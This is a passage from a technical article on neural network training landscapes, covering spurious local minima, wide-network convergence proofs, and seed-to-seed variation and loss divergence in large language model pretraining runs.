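If the random output weights are small enough, the third condition holds automatically. One of the four starts (w, a), (w, −a), (−w, a) and (−w, −a) meets the other two conditions. A random start therefore succeeds with probability at least one quarter, and trying all four sign combinations always works.

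They also proved that another of the four starts leads to the trap if the teacher's output weights nearly cancel. To measure how much this matters, they ran gradient descent from 5,000 random starts for each of several teachers. The columns below give the square of the sum of the teacher's output weights, divided by the sum of their squares. This ratio is zero if the weights cancel exactly and k if they are all equal.

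| Patches (k) | Ratio 0 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 9 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 49 | 50% | 61% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 57% | 63% | 75% | 90% |

Training often ends in a spurious local minimum, but restarting gets around this easily. The success rate never falls below about one half, so ten independent restarts would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

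A successful run can also look stuck for a while. In one example with 20 patches, the error fell slowly for about 200 steps and then much faster. It fell slowly at first because the filter started almost perpendicular to the teacher's and got only a weak signal.

The theorem depends on Gaussian inputs and non-overlapping patches, and it covers only networks with one filter. Du and colleagues left networks with several filters as an open problem.

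For very wide networks, there are convergence proofs with fewer restrictions on the data. The main idea, which Sun and colleagues explain, is short. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the network's output on example j with respect to all the weights, and let eⱼ be the error on that example. For N examples, the gradient of the squared loss is

(e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + e_N g_N)/N

If the vectors gⱼ are linearly independent, the gradient can be zero only if every error is zero. Training can then come to rest only at a global minimum.

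In the trap with three data points, the gradients are not independent. When all neurons are active, the output is linear in the input, so the gradient at x = 0 is the average of the gradients at x = −1 and x = 1. The errors at x = −1, 0 and 1 are ⅓, −⅔ and ⅓, so the gradients weighted by these errors sum to zero.

In an extremely wide network, the vectors gⱼ are linearly independent at a random start, and the weights move so little during training that the vectors stay independent. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of products gᵢ·gⱼ never falls below λ, then under gradient flow the loss after time t is at most e^(−2λt/N) times its starting value.

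The main weakness of these proofs is the width they require. According to Sun and colleagues, the proofs often need at least on the order of N² neurons per layer for N training examples, or about 2.5 billion for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues also cite experiments in which practical networks trained differently from this nearly linear approximation, so the theory may not explain why ordinary training works.

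Other proofs, from 2018 onward, let the number of neurons go to infinity and follow the distribution of their weights. The network's output is an average over this distribution, so the squared loss is convex in the distribution, even though it isn't convex in the individual weights. The proofs also require starting weights that are spread out widely enough, because gradient descent can't create new neurons where they are needed, only move existing ones. As Huang and colleagues point out, these results give little guidance on how wide a finite network has to be.

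### How much worse is a trap?

In the Gaussian problem, the spurious local minima are nearly as good as a perfect solution. Safran and Shamir's stuck runs at k = 20 had an average loss of 0.033, which leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained, by the earlier calculation.

The best linear model would have a loss of 0.91, so a stuck student has learned much more than the linear part of the task. Still, 1% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about a tenth of the target's standard deviation, which would be hard to notice if the labels were noisy but would matter in a task that needs precise outputs.

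Other local minima are much worse. In the convolutional network, a reversed neuron's output has a correlation of −1/(π − 1), or −0.47, with the original's. If the teacher's output weights add up to zero, the best output weights for the reversed neuron recover only 0.47² of the variance, or 22%. The all-active network with three data points does no better than predicting the average.

| Trap | Loss | Loss when always predicting the average | Variance unexplained |
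|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ReLU problem, n = k = 20 | 0.033 | 3.41 | 1% |
| Convolutional network, output weights adding up to zero | 0.133‖a\*‖² | 0.170‖a\*‖² | 78% |
| Three data points, all neurons active | 0.111 | 0.111 | 100% |

Every entry in the last column is calculated. The entries show that the claim that traps are nearly as good as the optimum can't hold for neural networks in general, so it has to be established separately for each kind of network and task.

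### How much the final loss varies between runs

Nobody knows the lowest loss a given large language model could reach, so researchers can't count how many training runs reach it. They can only repeat a run with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights, the data order, or both, and compare the results.

The differences in loss are small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 across five 300-million-parameter models, which corresponds to a change in perplexity of less than 1%. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave almost the same spread. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates a standard deviation of 0.0027 for a 50-million-parameter model trained on much more data.

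*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of repeated runs here, with 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Only two runs had a final accuracy, on any of four tasks, more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size, and they were also the only two with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56% at that size.

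The weight statistics of both runs began to differ from those of the other runs long before their accuracy dropped. This wasn't a useful early warning, however, because predicting the final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

There is less evidence for larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters had average task scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. *SPICE* (2026) uses one seed per configuration because of the cost and notes that other recent pretraining studies do the same.

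*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and finds that perplexity varies relatively little between random seeds, while accuracy on many benchmarks varies greatly. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks with equal loss can behave differently. The variation may shrink with model size, since *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

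Similar final losses show that training is repeatable, but not that it gets close to the best possible loss. In the Gaussian problem with 20 neurons, most runs end in a trap, but an observer who didn't know that a perfect solution exists could easily mistake the small gap in loss for ordinary variation between seeds. Large models could have shallow traps of this kind without anyone noticing. Similar final losses are evidence only against traps that training often falls into and that have much higher loss than the usual result.

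### Runs that fail

Developers of large models report failed runs, but most don't look like a run stuck at a local minimum. On a smooth surface, small enough gradient steps never raise the loss. A sudden jump in the loss therefore points to a step that was too large, an unusual batch of data, or a numerical error.

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured how often training diverges when the data contain random tokens. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 seeds per setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous lowest value for at least 600 steps.

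With clean data, none of the 20 runs at each model size diverged, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 14% at any one size. With noisy data, whether a run diverged could depend on the random seed. Of four example runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 15% noise, two diverged and two didn't. Adding layers increased the risk much more than widening them. A model with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its tokens were noise. The rates for noisy data come from the most harmful kind of noise found, so they probably overstate the risk from ordinary web text.

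High learning rates can also make results vary between seeds. *Straight to Zero* (2025) compares five seeds for a model with 111 million parameters and finds very little variation, except when the highest learning rate is held constant throughout training. Some of those runs never fully recover from a spike.

Problems of this kind still occur in the largest runs:

- In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of models with up to 375 billion parameters, loss spikes recurred until late in training. The developers handled them with restarts and by rolling back to earlier weights.
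- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to text with hardly any variety, such as one token repeated over and over. The developers filtered out such text.
- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike in the whole run, after the developers had built tools to catch numerical errors, experts that stop working, and runaway activations.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the failure that most resembles a trap. In the first few runs of Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, the loss fell normally at first. Then the work became unevenly divided among the experts, some of them collapsed, and the loss levelled off. Several fixes helped only for a while, so the developers made six changes at once, and it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. A collapsed expert is a little like a dead neuron, but nobody has shown that these runs had reached a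 local minimum.

Large-scale training is therefore reliable partly because people watch the runs, restart them and change the settings. Finished models are also selected, since developers release the runs that worked.

### Are trained networks at local minima at all?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that, because of mode connectivity, "local optima" is a "misnomer" for the solutions that training finds. In many networks, low-loss paths connect these solutions, which people used to picture as isolated points with high barriers between them.

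But a point on a flat valley floor can still be a local minimum in the sense used here, since no nearby point has a lower loss. The floor could also lie above the global minimum, in which case every point on it is a spurious local minimum, however far the floor extends. Wilson's argument is therefore a good objection to the idea of isolated solutions, but it doesn't show that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

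Wilson also writes that an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to find bad solutions. That remark is about how well networks do on new data once they have reached a low training loss, so it doesn't address whether training can get stuck before then.

Huang and colleagues take the opposite view of the landscape, calling the minima at matched width a "significant obstacle to optimisation" because most runs end in them and networks that start nearby stay there. This is hard to dispute for the networks they study, but it is less clear how much it matters elsewhere, since adding two neurons removes most of the problem at the sizes they tested.

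Sun and colleagues take a middle position, conjecturing that wide networks have bad regions but that these occupy so little of the landscape that a random start rarely leads to one. The absence of spurious valleys in wide networks supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different networks. Wilson has large overparameterized networks in mind, while Huang and colleagues study students with at most a few more neurons than the task requires. In the teacher-student setting, we can easily tell which case applies because the number of neurons required, k, is known. But nobody knows how many neurons it takes to predict text or recognize photographs, so we can't directly tell how many spare neurons a practical network has.
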